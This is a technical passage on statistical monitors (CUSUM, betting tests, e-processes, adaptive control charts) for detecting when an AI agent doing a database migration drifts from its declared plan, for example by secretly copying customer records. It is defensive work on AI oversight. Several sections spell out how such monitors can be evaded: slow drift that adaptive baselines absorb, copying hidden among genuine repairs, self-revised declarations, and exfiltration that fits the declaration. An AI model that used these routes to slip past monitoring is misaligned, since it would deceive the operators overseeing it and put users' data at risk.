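A good alarm rule has a long average run length and a short delay once drift begins. The delay depends on when drift begins and on what the monitor recorded before then. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, explain that no rule gives the shortest delay for every starting time, so theorists need a way to combine the delays for different starting times.

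Gary Lorden's criterion, from 1971, uses the worst case. For each possible starting call and each possible history before it, calculate the expected delay, and take the largest value:

worst delay = sup over ν and x_1, ..., x_{ν−1} of E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | x_1, ..., x_{ν−1}].

Here T is the call at which the alarm sounds, E_ν is the average when drift starts at call ν, and the plus sign means that an alarm before ν counts as zero delay. The best rule has the smallest worst-case delay among all rules with an average run length of at least γ. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the sum at zero when drift starts.

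Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when γ is large, a result that *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes as the first of its kind. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ if the observations are independent and both rates are known. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) reports strong arguments that the worst-case criterion is too pessimistic, because it assumes the least favourable history. That pessimism seems less of a fault for an agent that may be able to choose when to misbehave.

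For an honest agent, the average run length, meaning the average number of calls before a false alarm, is at least e^h. Each time the sum starts from zero, it has at most a 1 in e^h chance of reaching h before it next restarts. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h starts on average, and each start is followed by at least one call.

Suppose the operator wants no more than one false alarm per 100 migrations on average, which means an average run length of at least 40,000 calls. The threshold is then ln 40,000 = 10.6. After a rise to 15%, each call adds on average

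0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 = 0.0703

to the sum, so the delay is roughly 10.6/0.0703 = 151 calls. If drift began with the full copy at call 151, the alarm would come at about call 300, just as the last of the copying finished. If it began after call 250, the run would usually end first.

The operator can use a much lower threshold than the bound e^h suggests, because the bound is very cautious. After a restart, the first call is ordinary 95% of the time, which ends the attempt immediately, so the true chance that an attempt reaches h is much lower than 1 in e^h. In Steiner and Woodall's example, a threshold of 2.9 gives an average run length of about 1,300 patients, although e^2.9 is only 18. The table compares the bound with calculated values for the migration, assuming independent calls and scores of exactly 1.10 and −0.11. The delays assume that the sum is at zero when the rate rises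 to 15%.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed average run length, e^h | Calculated average run length | Chance of a false alarm in 400 honest calls | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 | 40,000 calls | 1.1 million calls | 0.04% | 141 calls |
| 8.0 | 3,000 | 79,000 | 0.5% | 105 |
| 6.3 | 540 | 15,600 | 2.4% | 81 |
| 5.0 | 150 | 4,200 | 9% | 63 |
| 4.0 | 55 | 1,500 | 22% | 49 |

At a threshold of 10.6, the delay is 141 calls rather than 151, mainly because the sum can't fall below zero when calls early in the drift happen to look normal. Lowering the threshold by 1 shortens the delay by about 15 calls and makes false alarms two to three times as frequent.

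At 6.3, the false-alarm rate is almost the same as the Shewhart chart's, so the comparison is fair. The delays below assume that drift starts at the beginning of a phase.

| Off-plan rate after the change | Shewhart chart, average delay | CUSUM with h = 6.3, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 410 calls | 257 calls |
| 15% | 104 | 81 |
| 30% | 50 | 26 |

CUSUM detects drift faster in every row, but much of its advantage at 30% comes from checking after every call instead of after every phase. At 10%, its average delay is longer than the 200 calls left after the middle of the run, so CUSUM would often miss the drift too.

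These are sudden jumps, but *GeomHerd* (2026) includes a small simulation of a steady rise in the average of a noisy measurement. With both charts set to the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM took a median of 28 steps to detect the rise, and a Shewhart rule took 49. This is good evidence for adding up small deviations, but only under textbook conditions, which the migration does not meet.

### Calls that come in bursts

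The calculations above treat each call as independent of the last, but the calls in an honest repair are not independent. The twelve calls that fixed the network fault would add 13.2 to the sum, enough to raise an alarm even at a threshold of 10.6. At a threshold of 6.3, the alarm would come on the sixth repair call. If a network fault affects one honest migration in 20, repairs alone would raise false alarms in about 5% of runs, twice the rate in the table.

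The remedy is to score each call given what came before it. Xie recommends looking for changes in the distribution of a score given its past, and Tartakovsky and colleagues describe the theory. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM stays close to optimal with dependent data if each score uses probabilities conditional on the history. A single running sum generally no longer works then, so Lai proposed searching for the start of the change only within a recent window. Another option is to use tests whose guarantees hold for dependent calls without a full model of the dependence.

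Suppose an honest agent starts a burst of repair calls at 1% of its calls and has an 80% chance of making another after each one, which gives roughly the same 5% off-plan rate. If drift triples how often these bursts start but doesn't change their length, the first call of a burst scores ln 3 = 1.10 and the rest score nothing, so the whole network repair counts as one event.

The discount also removes most of the evidence. With the same average run length, the expected delay rises from 81 calls to about 350, which is most of the migration. It makes sense to apply the discount only to diagnostic calls and keep a separate sum for other off-plan calls, such as reading records from a table that the agent has already finished copying. An honest agent is less likely to make those calls in bursts, so each one should count at its full score. An agent that hid copying among genuine repairs would then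 gain nothing from the discount.

### Phases with different normal rates

In the invented rehearsals, the off-plan rate was 6.0% in the three copying phases and 2.8% elsewhere, so a CUSUM shouldn't expect 5% everywhere.

Surgeons have a similar problem, because some patients are much more likely to die than others. Their solution is a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which scores each case against its own expected risk. In Steiner and Woodall's version, p_t is the expected probability of a death and R is the increase in the odds that the chart should detect. For the migration, p_t is the expected probability that call t is off-plan, and the scores are

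- ln[R / (1 − p_t + R p_t)] for an off-plan call
- ln[1 / (1 − p_t + R p_t)] for any other call.

A rise from 5% to 15% multiplies the odds by 3.35. With R set to that value, an off-plan call scores 1.08 in a copying phase and 1.15 elsewhere, a small difference. An ordinary call scores −0.13 in a copying phase and −0.06 elsewhere. The adjustment therefore works mostly by making the sum fall about twice as fast on ordinary calls in phases where honest agents often go off plan.

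The expected rate can also depend on other signs of difficulty. Cordier and colleagues estimated the risk of each operation from details such as the patient's age, other illnesses and whether the surgery was urgent. They fitted their models to one set of operations, then monitored the same 45 surgeons on 10,974 others. An operator could use rehearsal data to set a higher expected rate for large tables or for periods when the old server is returning errors. The evidence of difficulty should come from the servers, because an agent that could report its own job as difficult could raise its own expected rate.

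### One short run

Average run length was designed for production lines that run continuously, so an average of 15,600 calls until a false alarm is hard to apply to a single migration of 400 calls. It is more useful for a group of agents. A company that runs fifty migrations a day makes 20,000 calls a day, so a threshold of 6.3 would produce about 1.2 false alarms a day, and a threshold of 10.6 would produce about one every two months.

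For a single run, the operator should limit the chance of any false alarm before the run ends. Gomon and colleagues describe this as one of the two usual ways to choose a threshold, and their software finds the threshold by simulating many undisturbed processes over a fixed period. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists the probability of a false alarm by a given time as a criterion separate from average run length.

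Without simulation, an operator can still bound the chance of a false alarm within n calls. It is at most n × e^(−h), because there are n possible starting calls and each has at most a 1 in e^h chance of leading to an alarm. With n = 400 and h = 10.6, the bound is 1%. The true chance, given in the table, is about 0.04%, so an operator who can simulate honest runs or replay rehearsals can choose a lower threshold and detect drift about 60 calls sooner. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) warns that with yes-or-no observations the sum takes only certain values, so it is generally impossible to hit a chosen average run length exactly.

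Neither method makes detection much easier, because a short run limits the evidence. If drift starts at call 350, the monitor has 50 calls in which to detect it, and an agent with a 15% off-plan rate makes only seven or eight off-plan calls in that time. The operator could carry the sum over from one migration to the next when the same agent does similar jobs, but that would mainly help with later runs.

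### Drift of unknown size, and an uncertain honest rate

The scores of 1.10 and −0.11 are optimal only if the rate rises to 15%. An agent whose rate rises to 9% makes nearly twice as many off-plan calls as the declaration allows, but the sum does not tend to grow, so any alarm is largely due to chance. Gomon and colleagues warn that wrongly guessing the size of the change can cause long delays in detection.

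One remedy is to estimate the size of the change from the data as the run proceeds. Gomon and colleagues generally prefer this, but they note that the estimate can be unstable until enough events have accumulated. That is a serious drawback in a run with only a handful of off-plan calls. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe another approach, which averages the evidence over many possible sizes of change.

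For the migration, it is probably simplest to run several CUSUMs at once, such as one each for rises to 10%, 15% and 30%, and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. Running three charts increases the chance of a false alarm, so the operator can add about ln 3 = 1.1 to each threshold to compensate. This delays detection on the 15% chart by about 16 calls, which seems reasonable for covering both a slow leak and a sudden burst of copying.

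The rate of off-plan calls in honest runs is also uncertain, because the 20 rehearsals gave an interval of about 3% to 5%. If the true rate in deployment is 6%, the threshold of 6.3 gives a false alarm in about 9% of honest runs instead of 2.4%. This is a good reason to base the scores on the declared limit of 5% rather than the rehearsal average of 4%, although an agent that normally makes fewer off-plan calls then has more room to drift unnoticed.

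### Tests on language models

The clearest comparison of CUSUM with simpler alarms is *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), which tests them on hallucinations (invented statements) in a model's text. The study used 2,700 generated texts, and people had marked a hallucination in 943 of them. The detectors read each text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Itkin counted the tokens between the start of the hallucination and the alarm. All the detectors had the same rate of one false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens.

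| Detector | Average delay when it caught the start | Share of starts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| More flexible score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, was nearly three times as fast as the linear score. Itkin estimates that most of the 19.3 tokens saved came from a better score for each token, which saved 12.9, while adding up evidence with CUSUM saved 4.5. The remaining 1.9 could be chance.

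The delays also leave out the cases that a detector missed, and the fastest detector missed the most. When Itkin counted each miss as lasting to the end of the text, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed the wrong statistical distribution took about 41 tokens, which was worse than the linear score with no accumulation. For the migration, this suggests that the operator should work on distinguishing harmful off-plan calls from harmless ones before choosing a chart.

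Itkin's results also show that the delay formulas can be unreliable over short stretches of dependent data. For the best detector, the formula for independent observations predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens and the formula for dependent observations predicted about 126, but the observed delay was 11.5. Operators should therefore treat the 81 or 151 calls calculated above as a rough guide until they have tested these figures in rehearsals with deliberate drift.

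Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM on agents that use tools. Dubey trained a small model on healthy runs to predict each step from the previous ones, then used CUSUM to add up the prediction errors. The collection contained 2,823 runs, many with deliberately introduced faults such as loops, repeated tool errors and a change of goal.

Dubey found that CUSUM's advantage over a detector that judged each step separately grew with the number of steps remaining after a fault began. CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained and 40 points higher when nine or more remained. This pattern is what the theory predicts, but the two monitors also scored individual steps differently, so accumulating evidence may not explain the whole gap.

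After calibration on one model, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model restored most of its accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Both results support giving each new model its own rehearsals.

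Simple checks did better than the statistical monitor where they applied. On one set of runs, Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. The simple checks used code to recalculate the agent's totals from the tool results and check that the agent had made every required call. They caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The checkpoints in the migration's declaration are checks of this sort, so CUSUM should supplement rather than replace them.

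Dubey's monitors caught most sudden changes of goal in four of five sets of runs, but every monitor based on step-by-step surprise missed slow changes. If an agent changes slowly enough, each step is easy to predict from the one before. A declaration might help because the monitor would compare call 350 with what the operator approved before call 1, instead of with call 349. But Dubey used a baseline learned from healthy runs, and no published experiment appears to have tested CUSUM on tool calls scored against a declared trajectory.

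## Sequential tests that treat the declaration as a hypothesis

The false-alarm rates and delays calculated for CUSUM assume that an agent's calls are independent, but an honest agent's calls often come in bursts. A betting test doesn't need this assumption. It treats the declaration as a hypothesis, such as "whatever has happened so far, the next call has at most a 5% chance of being off-plan", and places imaginary bets against it. If the hypothesis is true, the bets can't make money on average, so large winnings are evidence against it.

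### Betting against the declaration

The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each call, it fixes a multiplier for every possible outcome, and after the call it multiplies its wealth by the multiplier for the outcome that occurred. It can choose any non-negative multipliers whose average is at most 1 under every probability distribution the declaration allows. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) calls a bet with such multipliers fair. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest chance of a false alarm the operator will accept. For α = 1%, the alarm comes at a wealth of 100.

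Suppose the operator of the migration wants to detect a rise in the off-plan rate from 5% to 15%. The natural bet multiplies wealth by 0.15/0.05 = 3 for an off-plan call and by 0.85/0.95 = 17/19, or about 0.895, for any other call. (The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM scores, 1.10 and −0.11.) If the honest rate is p, the average multiplier is

3p + (17/19)(1 − p),

which is exactly 1 when p is 5% and lower when p is lower. The bet is therefore fair for any honest rate up to 5%. The software should use the exact fraction, because rounding it up to 0.895 gives the monitor a tiny advantage that compounds to about 10% over 400 calls.

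The monitor's wealth is a product of multipliers, so its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier, and the bet with the highest average multiplier isn't the best one. Kurečka and colleagues show this with an agent that moves along a line of cells. According to the model, a step to the right succeeds 65–85% of the time, but wind has raised the true rate to 95%. One fair bet multiplies wealth by 1/0.85 after a success and by 0 after a slip. Its average multiplier under the true rate is 1.12, but the first slip leaves the monitor with nothing. A bet with multipliers of 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip leaves some wealth after each slip and reaches a wealth of 20 in about 67 steps. For the migration, with an off-plan rate of 15%, the average logarithm of the multiplier equals the average CUSUM score, 0.0703 per call.

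For wealth to reach 100, its logarithm has to grow by ln 100 = 4.61, which takes about 4.61/0.0703 = 66 calls. If the agent starts drifting at the first call, the alarm comes in phase 2, before the agent has copied any records.

### Looking after every call

A conventional significance test is designed for one look at the data. It produces a p-value, the chance of results at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking a p-value as data arrive is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. If a monitor that checks after each of 400 calls checked less often to avoid this, it would detect misbehaviour later.

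Betting tests avoid the problem because of a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the hypothesis is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 100. All its bets were fair, so its average final wealth over many honest runs is at most 1. At most 1% of those runs can therefore end with 100 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 1. The argument holds for runs of any length, however often the monitor checks its wealth.

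The test doesn't require independence either, because each bet only has to be fair given everything that happened before it. The wealth from a series of fair bets is the simplest example of what statisticians call an e-process. An e-process is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1 whatever stopping rule is used.

Assuming independence is risky for AI agents in general. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one did. The paper's betting test makes an assumption only about the average outcome given the past, so it does not require independence. Its measured false-alarm rate was at most 4.71% at every permitted bet size.

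But bursts can cause false alarms if the declaration doesn't account for them. If a repair call has an 80% chance of being followed by another, as assumed earlier, the hypothesis "at most 5%, whatever has happened so far" is false during a repair. The twelve calls that fixed the network fault would multiply wealth by 3^12, or 531,441. The operator can declare a limit of 85% for the call after a diagnostic call, and the monitor can skip its bet on that call by setting both multipliers to 1. The whole repair then multiplies wealth by 3. As with CUSUM, the exemption should cover only diagnostic calls.

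The monitor can also change its bets during the run, as long as each bet is fixed before its outcome is known. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) have a language model suggest what may have changed in a stream of text or images, and the monitor then bets on that suggestion. On three real datasets, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm rate. During the migration, a reviewer who notices at call 220 that the agent has reread a finished table could shift the bets towards such reads from call 221 onwards. A bet against a declared limit needs no sample of normal behaviour, whereas Zhou and colleagues have to estimate normal behaviour from one, so their guarantee is only approximate, although samples of 30 were enough in their tests.

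### Drift that starts late

The simple test has the same weakness as a CUSUM without restarts, because the monitor loses money while the agent is honest. After 200 calls, ten of them off-plan, wealth is

3^10 × (17/19)^190 = 0.00004.

If the rate then rises to 15%, the logarithm of the monitor's wealth has to grow by 10.15 to recover the loss and by another 4.61 to reach 100. This total of 14.76 takes about 14.76/0.0703 = 210 calls. Only 200 calls remain, so the run will typically end before the monitor's wealth reaches 100.

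The monitor takes longer to detect the drift if the agent behaved better earlier. It needs about 245 calls if 4% of the agent's calls before call 200 were off-plan, and about 380 if none were.

The repair is to open a new bet before every call, each with its own wealth of 1, and to watch the total. A bet that opens at call 201 carries no losses from the first 200 calls. The monitor doesn't need to store hundreds of separate bets, because they all use the same multiplier e_t at call t. If M_t is the total after call t, then

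M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × e_t, with M_0 = 0.

The alarm threshold has to be higher because the monitor now starts 400 bets instead of one. Suppose it sets aside a fund of 400 units before the run and uses 1 unit to start a new bet at each call. By Ville's inequality, the fund has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, to 40,000. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, state the general rule that with a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within m calls is at most m/A. Here that is 400/40,000, or 1%. If the agent uses all 440 calls the declaration permits, the bound is 1.1%.

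With this threshold, the monitor can catch drift that starts after call 200. The total never falls far, because the most recent bets haven't had time to lose much. After a long series of ordinary calls it settles at 8.5, where the new stakes balance the losses. Adding the stake for call 201 gives 9.5, which has to grow about 4,200-fold to reach 40,000. At a rate of 15%, this takes roughly 119 calls, and later bets shorten the wait a little. The alarm comes at around call 320 instead of after the run, but this is still too late to prevent the copying, which ends at call 300. Drift from the first call also takes up to 85 calls longer to detect than with a single bet, because the threshold is 400 times as high.

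CUSUM follows the largest of the restarted bets instead of their total. With the same threshold, the total never raises an alarm later than CUSUM does, but it raises more false alarms. For an honest agent with a rate of exactly 5%, the average total after t calls is t, so the average run length equals the average total at the alarm. This average is between 40,000 and about 120,000, because the last call can at most triple the total. CUSUM's average run length at this threshold is about 1.1 million calls if calls are independent. *E-detectors* (2022), which introduced these restarted tests, proves their lower bound on the average run length without assuming independence.

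If nobody knows how long a run might last, the monitor can't divide its stakes equally. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the bet that opens at step τ a stake of 1/(τ(τ+1)). These stakes add up to 1 over an unlimited run, so the alarm threshold stays at 1/α. But the bet that opens at call 201 has a stake of only about 1/40,600. To reach 100 by itself, it has to grow about 4 million-fold, which takes about 217 calls at a rate of 15%. Equal stakes are much better for the migration, because the declaration limits its length.

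### A declaration as a set of allowed probabilities

A limit on off-plan calls is a crude hypothesis because it puts every permitted call into one category. Kurečka and colleagues describe a much richer kind, a robust model, which gives a set of probability distributions for the next step after every possible history. The process is consistent with the model if its true distribution is always in the set, and that distribution can change at every step. Their main concern is whether an environment behaves as engineers assumed, but the theory applies to anything a model predicts from a finite list of outcomes, including the type of an agent's next call.

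The probability ranges suggested earlier for phase 5 are a model of this kind: 75–90% copies, 10–20% checks and at most 5% anything else. Suppose the agent has almost stopped checking its work. Only 2% of its calls are checks and the rest are copies, so its off-plan count is zero and its surprise score falls. A bet on the missing checks can still detect the change. It multiplies wealth by 0.2 for a check and by 49/45, or about 1.089, for anything else. If 10% of calls are checks, the average multiplier is

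0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 49/45 = 1,

and more checks make it lower, so the bet is fair for every distribution in the declared ranges. With 2% checks, wealth grows by about 5% per call and reaches 100 in about 90 calls. If the same ranges apply to all three copying phases, which last 150 calls, the monitor can catch an agent that has stopped checking from the start of phase 4.

Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for any monitor that keeps the chance of a false alarm within α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that never raises its alarm later, on any history the model allows. The theorem covers sets that constrain each step separately and are defined by a finite number of linear limits, such as the ranges above. It doesn't hold for every kind of hypothesis. For example, it wouldn't cover a declaration that limited only the average off-plan rate over the run, to below 5%. The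 theorem also doesn't identify the best bets, which depend on what the agent is actually doing.

#### Choosing what the bets depend on

The monitor has to learn good bets from the run, and how quickly it learns depends on which features of each step the bets use. Kurečka and colleagues compare three choices of features on a line of 13 cells. The agent tries to go left 90% of the time, but a wind that the model leaves out always pushes it to the right. The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm at α = 5%. A monitor given the true wind would need about 130 steps.

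| What the bets depend on | Best fixed bet | Monitor learns as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The exact cell, direction and next cell | Not reported | 2,100 |
| Only the probability the model gave to the outcome | 650 | 1,200 |
| The positions of the cells, plus that probability | 175 | 350 |

The first monitor is slow because it collects evidence about the wind separately in each cell. The second combines evidence from the whole line but doesn't separate left moves from right moves. If the agent tries both directions equally often, the second monitor can't detect the wind, because the extra successes in one direction cancel the extra slips in the other.

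Both mistakes are easy to make with the migration. A monitor that bet separately on each of the 12 tables would have only about 33 calls per table to learn from. A monitor that used only the improbability of each call could miss an agent that checks one table too often and another hardly at all. A better monitor would use a few features that several kinds of misbehaviour would share, such as the data's destination and whether the agent has already finished copying the table it is reading.

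In the main experiment, Kurečka and colleagues tested 925 combinations of environment, modelling error and type of model, with 300 simulated runs of 10,000 steps for each. They averaged the wealth of 300 bettors with different settings, so they did not have to choose a single bet. In the 148 combinations where the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit. In the other combinations, a reference monitor given the correct model raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The averaged monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for bets based only on the model's probabilities and 21.5% for bets on individual transitions. In the grid worlds, giving the averaged monitor the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the error.

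The calculations take at most 6.5 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for an agent. But the tests used simulated communication protocols, dice, circuits and grids, with no language models, and the runs were 25 times as long as the migration. A monitor that needs 350 steps to learn about the wind would still be learning for most of a 400-call run.

### Testing whether play follows a policy

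Some declarations give an exact probability for each action in each situation, which game theorists call a policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, test whether players in a game follow such a policy. After each action, the monitor multiplies its wealth by

probability of the action under a suspected alternative / probability under the target policy.

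If the player follows the target policy, this ratio averages 1, so the bet is fair. With n players, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth for any of them reaches n/α, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α. A company that wanted at most a 1% chance of a false alarm on a day with fifty migrations would need a threshold of 5,000 for each migration.

Small deviations take much longer to detect than large ones. If a player follows the alternative policy a fraction ε of the time, the expected delay grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε makes the delay about four times as long. Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a soccer game on a 5 × 4 grid, where the attacker sometimes followed a timid policy that replaced 90% of forward moves with retreating or waiting. They ran 150 trials at each of five values of ε between 5% and 50%, and the detection times followed the predicted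 curve.

The migration shows the same pattern. These delays assume a single bet at α = 1%, drift from the first call and the best multipliers for each rate:

| Off-plan rate, declared limit 5% | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| 15% | 66 calls |
| 10% | 223 |
| 7.5% | 802 |

An agent can go off plan at a rate of 7.5%, which is 1.5 times the rate the declaration allows, and this test will rarely catch it in one run.

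The operator doesn't need to know ε in advance. In a second game, on a 10 × 10 grid, one predator was supposed to move at random but secretly chased its prey for an unknown share of the time. Gauthier and colleagues averaged bets aimed at five possible shares, and the delay still grew as 1/ε². In one sample game, where the share was 60%, wealth reached 30.2 after eight moves, above the threshold of 20. The operator could similarly divide the monitor's starting wealth among bets aimed at several off-plan rates, which would add about as much delay as running several CUSUMs.

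The method requires exact probabilities for the target policy, which nobody has for a language model doing a new task. The policy must also give every action that might occur a nonzero probability, because a single action with zero probability makes both wealth and surprise infinite. Gauthier and colleagues mixed 5% random play into the soccer policy to prevent this.

The false-alarm rate stayed within the permitted limit in their experiments, often well below it. A separate test of whether two players' behaviour was in equilibrium permitted a rate of 20%. Small bets produced 3 false alarms in 300 honest runs (1%), and much larger bets raised the rate to 15.3%.

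### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language-model agents but tests a different hypothesis, that the current run will end in a correct answer. A second model, the verifier, scores the run after each step. The test statistic measures how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If it gets high enough, the system stops the agent to save the computation needed to finish the run.

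Sadhuka and colleagues must estimate this ratio from past runs, so the bets may not be quite fair, and a threshold of 1/α may let the false alarm rate exceed α. They instead record the statistic's highest value in each of a separate set of successful runs and place the threshold near the top of those values. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, when the user allows the system to stop at most 40% of successful runs.

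| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, unadjusted | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the model answered 57% correctly when it could finish every attempt. With E-valuator it answered 49% correctly and used 84% of the tokens, while the verifier-based methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing attempt, and the other methods took at least 6.8. This trade-off is useful for someone who runs thousands of low-stakes attempts, but it would be a bad one for the migration, where stopping an honest agent halfway could leave the company with two incomplete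 databases.

Calibration on past runs also needs far more data than the migration provides. If an operator wants a false-alarm rate of 1% and divides that allowance as Sadhuka and colleagues do, the method needs about 765 successful runs, and with fewer it never raises an alarm. With the 20 rehearsals, the operator can guarantee a false-alarm rate no lower than about 14% at 95% confidence. A bet against a declared limit can guarantee 1% without rehearsals, but only if the limit holds for honest runs, and the operator still needs rehearsals to check that it does.

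The choice of hypothesis matters even more than the data. An agent that completes the migration and also steals the records would count as successful, so E-valuator's test would give no grounds for stopping it.

### What an alarm is evidence for

Ville's inequality limits how often the monitor raises an alarm when the declaration is true. An alarm is therefore evidence that the declaration is false, but a declaration can be false without any misbehaviour. The chance that the agent behind a particular alarm is honest also depends on how common misbehaviour is and how often the monitor catches it, so it isn't simply the 1% limit.

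The simplest innocent explanation for an alarm is that the operator set the limit too low. If honest agents go off plan in 6% of calls, the bet with multipliers of 3 and 17/19 returns 1.021 on average instead of 1, and over 400 calls expected wealth grows to more than 4,000 times its starting value. The guarantee then no longer applies. Most honest runs would still end without an alarm, because typical wealth still shrinks when 6% of calls are off plan, but Ville's inequality alone would no longer give the operator a useful bound on the share of honest runs that raise one.

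The measurement may also have changed. If a language model serves as the judge and labels calls as off-plan, an update to that model can raise the count even if the agent behaves as before. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a betting test that uses human labels to determine whether the agent or the judge has changed. For the migration, a reviewer could relabel some earlier calls by hand and compare the results with the judge's labels before blaming the agent.

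Even when someone has misbehaved, the test can flag the wrong party. Gauthier and colleagues simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players, of whom 15 chose evenly among the three moves and 5 favoured rock. The test checked whether any player could do better by switching moves. It mostly flagged the 15 who chose evenly, because they could now gain by playing paper more often. The alarms were correct, since the game was no longer in equilibrium, but the flagged players hadn't caused the change. In the migration, the agent could likewise be flagged if another program altered the old tables and the agent made dozens of off-plan calls to deal with the damage.

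The bets also cannot detect misbehaviour that fits the declaration. If the agent makes the declared "backup" to outside storage and no off-plan calls, the total of the restarted bets never exceeds 8.5, far below the threshold of 40,000.

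## Revising the declaration during a task

Suppose at call 160 of the migration, the agent finds 900 scanned contracts among the customer records. They are too large to copy in normal batches, so the agent needs extra calls to a file-splitting tool that isn't in the declaration. If the declaration can't change, the monitor will raise alarms about good work. But if the agent can change it at will, it can make the declaration match whatever it does, and the monitor will detect nothing. A revision, meaning a change to the declaration after the task has begun, therefore needs its own rules.

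*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and revisable plans on the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Without any defence, the agent completed 63.6% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack, and 30.7% of attacks succeeded. Holding the agent to a plan written in advance cut successful attacks to 2.1%, but also cut completed tasks to 43.2%. When the system could approve changes to the plan, the agent completed 58.5% of tasks and 5.4% of attacks succeeded. Allowing revisions thus recovered three-quarters of the lost tasks but let through about two and a half times as many attacks as the fixed plan. The fixed plan did much worse on tasks that needed three or more calls, which suggests it would do poorly on a task that needs 400.

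Their system approves any off-plan call that only reads data. For other off-plan calls, a language model checks whether the change fits the user's request. Automatically approving reads would be dangerous in the migration, because reading extra customer records is the first step in stealing them.

Users seem to notice unwanted departures from a plan much more often than rigidity. Among the user reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 763 (11.5%) described an agent leaving an expected or approved course, and 35 (0.5%) described one that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These figures count complaints and don't measure failure rates, but they are a reason not to approve every change an agent requests.

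### Fixed and adaptive baselines

The clearest treatment of this dilemma is a simulation by Helm and colleagues. Five agents, each with its own store of questions and answers, face a set of 50 questions. Ten of these have answers that change over time, as the answer to a question about the weather would, and the other 40 have fixed answers. At each step, every agent asks another agent five questions and can store the replies. The monitor reduces the group's behaviour to one number per step and plots it on a Shewhart chart, with limits calculated from a reference window of earlier steps.

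The chart raised repeated alarms with fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, because the agents kept learning after step 300. Adaptive limits, recalculated at every step from the previous 200 steps, adjusted to this learning, so the chart raised few alarms.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent a saboteur. From step 400, it answered a growing share of questions, up to 75%, with a planted phrase. When the share rose over 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it rose over 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the sabotage, and the charted number mostly stayed within them. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

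A lasting shift is visible to an adaptive chart only while it is entering the reference window. If the average jumps by δ, then j steps later, j of the 200 reference steps already include the jump. The expected gap between a new observation and the reference average is

δ × (1 − j/200).

The gap halves after 100 steps and closes after 200, and the chart is then no more likely to raise an alarm than before the jump. A monitor that used the migration's last 100 calls as its baseline would adapt even faster. If the off-plan rate rose from 5% to 15% after call 150, the baseline would reach 10% by call 200 and 15% by call 250. The agent could then copy the last 10,000 records at three times the declared off-plan rate without looking unusual.

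CUSUM has the same weakness if it takes its reference from recent data. It keeps the evidence it gathered while the shift was entering the window, but an attacker who changes behaviour slowly enough prevents that evidence from building up. With a fixed reference, CUSUM also accumulates deviations caused by honest learning and raises false alarms.

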